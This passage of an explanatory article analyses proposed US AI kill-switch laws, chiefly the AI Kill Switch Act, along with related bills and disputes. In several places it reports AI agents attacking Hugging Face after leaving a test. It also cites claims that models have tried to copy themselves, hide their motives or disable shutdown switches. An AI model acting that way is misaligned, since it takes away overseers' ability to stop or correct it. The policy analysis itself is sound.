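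Officials therefore stopped Anthropic's two models in June with an order under existing export-control powers. That month they also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and the company complied under protest, although the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements.

Two years earlier, a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant halting training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous.

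Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026, which Feldgoise and colleagues list among recent kill-switch proposals. The order is meant to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch, with help from an expert panel. A governor's order directs state agencies, so imposing a general duty on private developers would probably still require a law.

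### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The pharmacy would therefore be exempt, though its supplier might not be. A start-up in its first year of sales would also be exempt, however dangerous its model, as would a developer that publishes a model's weights without hosting it. These limits could change, because the Department of Homeland Security would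 have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, taking into account what the technology can do and how its weights are made available.

Covered companies would need the technical ability to do four things:

1. stop the model from producing output
2. cut off users' access
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department has identified as a risk
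4. shut the system down.

The bill doesn't explain how the first differs from the last. The third is the most useful in ordinary cases because it stops one attacker without affecting anyone else.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures matched to the severity of the risk, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists some of these among the things companies would have to be able to do, but the Act's text obliges the department only to consider requiring them.

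An emergency order would need a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

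The Secretary of Homeland Security would make the finding through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The ordered action would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would then verify that it had.

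A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in effect meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore wait a week from the order for an outcome. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

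Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. That $20 million is about 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but about three and a half hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion. The largest companies might therefore lose less by paying than by stopping. If they chose to pay, the government would have to rely on its power to sue for a court order.

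The bill is vaguer than the European trading rule on several points.

| | EU trading rule | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must be able to stop | Any or all unexecuted orders | The system | Output, user access, chosen accounts or the whole system |
| Who carries out the stop | The firm or, in some cases, the trading venue | The people to whom the deployer gives oversight | The company, by its own choice or on a government order |
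| How fast | Immediately | No time given | As soon as practicable after an order |
| Tracing an action to its source | Algorithm and trader, desk or client | Automatic logs | Records preserved after an order |
| Routine test | Yearly test of plans for disruption | No specific test of the stop | None specified |

The lack of a required test matters more because, under the bill, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. On a literal reading, a company whose switch failed during an emergency because of a bug would escape a penalty by fixing the bug within that time. A company that never tested its switch would also discover fewer defects. The bill leaves this gap to the department, which could perhaps close it in its rules, since a duty to "maintain" a capability may imply a duty to check it.

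### Other proposals and their prospects

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Despite the headline, the Senate did not vote against the bill.

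Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks and possible safeguards first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, has also announced kill-switch legislation in the House.

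None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the current Congress to pass it before its term ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill, though under better conditions, because his party will control both chambers and has elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the party's majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also reports that incoming committee leaders are already competing for control of AI policy, which could slow any bill.

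As introduced, a separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to a later summary from one of its sponsors, the bill would keep state laws that protect people more. Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed.

The UK government has declined to legislate for a kill switch. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on advanced AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

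### Where supporters and critics disagree

Supporters want companies to have a working switch before a crisis. Congress set a precedent in 1893, when it required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. Some in the industry also support a legal process. During the June dispute, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it used a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

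Perez found that about 80 per cent of AI incidents had no stop, which is some evidence for a legal duty to provide one. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents separately, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. This makes the result harder to bias, but both models can misread an incident in the same way. The finding also does not show that a legal duty would have prevented the harm, because in some cases no stop was possible.

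The House bill requires a technical capability. This requirement also suits agents better than informational harms, because agents mostly lacked such a capability, whereas the gap for informational harms was mostly legal or institutional.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when. The House bill is fairly clear on the first two points. On when a stop would be justified, its thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million are clear, but its definition of loss of control is not. The definition covers a system that acts against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill doesn't define, and it requires no actual harm. If a company's agents handled 10 million tasks a day and one in a million met this definition, the company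 would have to report ten incidents a day, each of which could justify an emergency order of some kind.

The definition may also be too narrow. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover such a case. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still working on the test, and that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The model was also unreleased, which may put it outside the bill, since covered companies are identified by the systems they sell. Congress could settle the testing question by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

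A government could also use the power to punish a company or help its rivals. The bill's required finding, proportionality rule, report to Congress and court review offer some protection. But the Secretary who issues the order also hears the first appeal, no independent body has to approve the order beforehand, and the order has no expiry date. An order that lapsed after two weeks unless a court renewed it would still allow a fast stop and force the government to show its evidence soon.

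These limits also wouldn't bind officials who used another law. The stated reason for the June order was a method of getting past a filter, which doesn't clearly match any of the four incidents. But the bill leaves export controls unchanged, so a government that couldn't meet the new test could use those controls again.

Someone who forged an emergency order, or took over the account that carries it out, could take a widely used model offline. The bill partly reduces this risk by giving the department no direct access to companies' servers, so there is no central control to hijack. However, it sets no security standard for the companies' own switches and no method for checking that an order is genuine. The department could address both in the voluntary standards it must publish within 180 days, but the binding rules are due three months earlier.

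The system might also resist being stopped. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that capable models could copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch, and says they have already been caught trying all three. A legal duty can't make a switch work against such a model. The bill treats concealment and interference with a shutdown as grounds for an emergency order, so the government could act on an early warning. But the order would work only if the company had another way to stop the system.

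Paul's objection was about everyone who depends on AI. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. The House bill would not require this of doctors, whose revenue is far below its threshold. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* likewise predicts that the bill would mainly affect major developers and system builders. But a doctor whose software relies on one of these companies' models would still lose the analysis if that model were stopped.

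The bill only partly deals with such users. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and the company would have to tell users about an order where practicable, possibly after the service had stopped. Nobody would have to compensate users or reserve capacity for them elsewhere. TechTarget advises technology executives to consider shutdown terms in their supplier contracts before any law requires it. Such a contract could specify how much warning the pharmacy gets, which older model stays available, and who pays for the extra pharmacists.

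The bill also has no procedure for ending an order once the danger has passed. In June, the government restored access in stages after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Perez notes that current stop laws almost entirely neglect restoring access. Without a stated test for restarting, a company wouldn't know what evidence to prepare, and its customers couldn't judge whether to wait for the model or switch suppliers.
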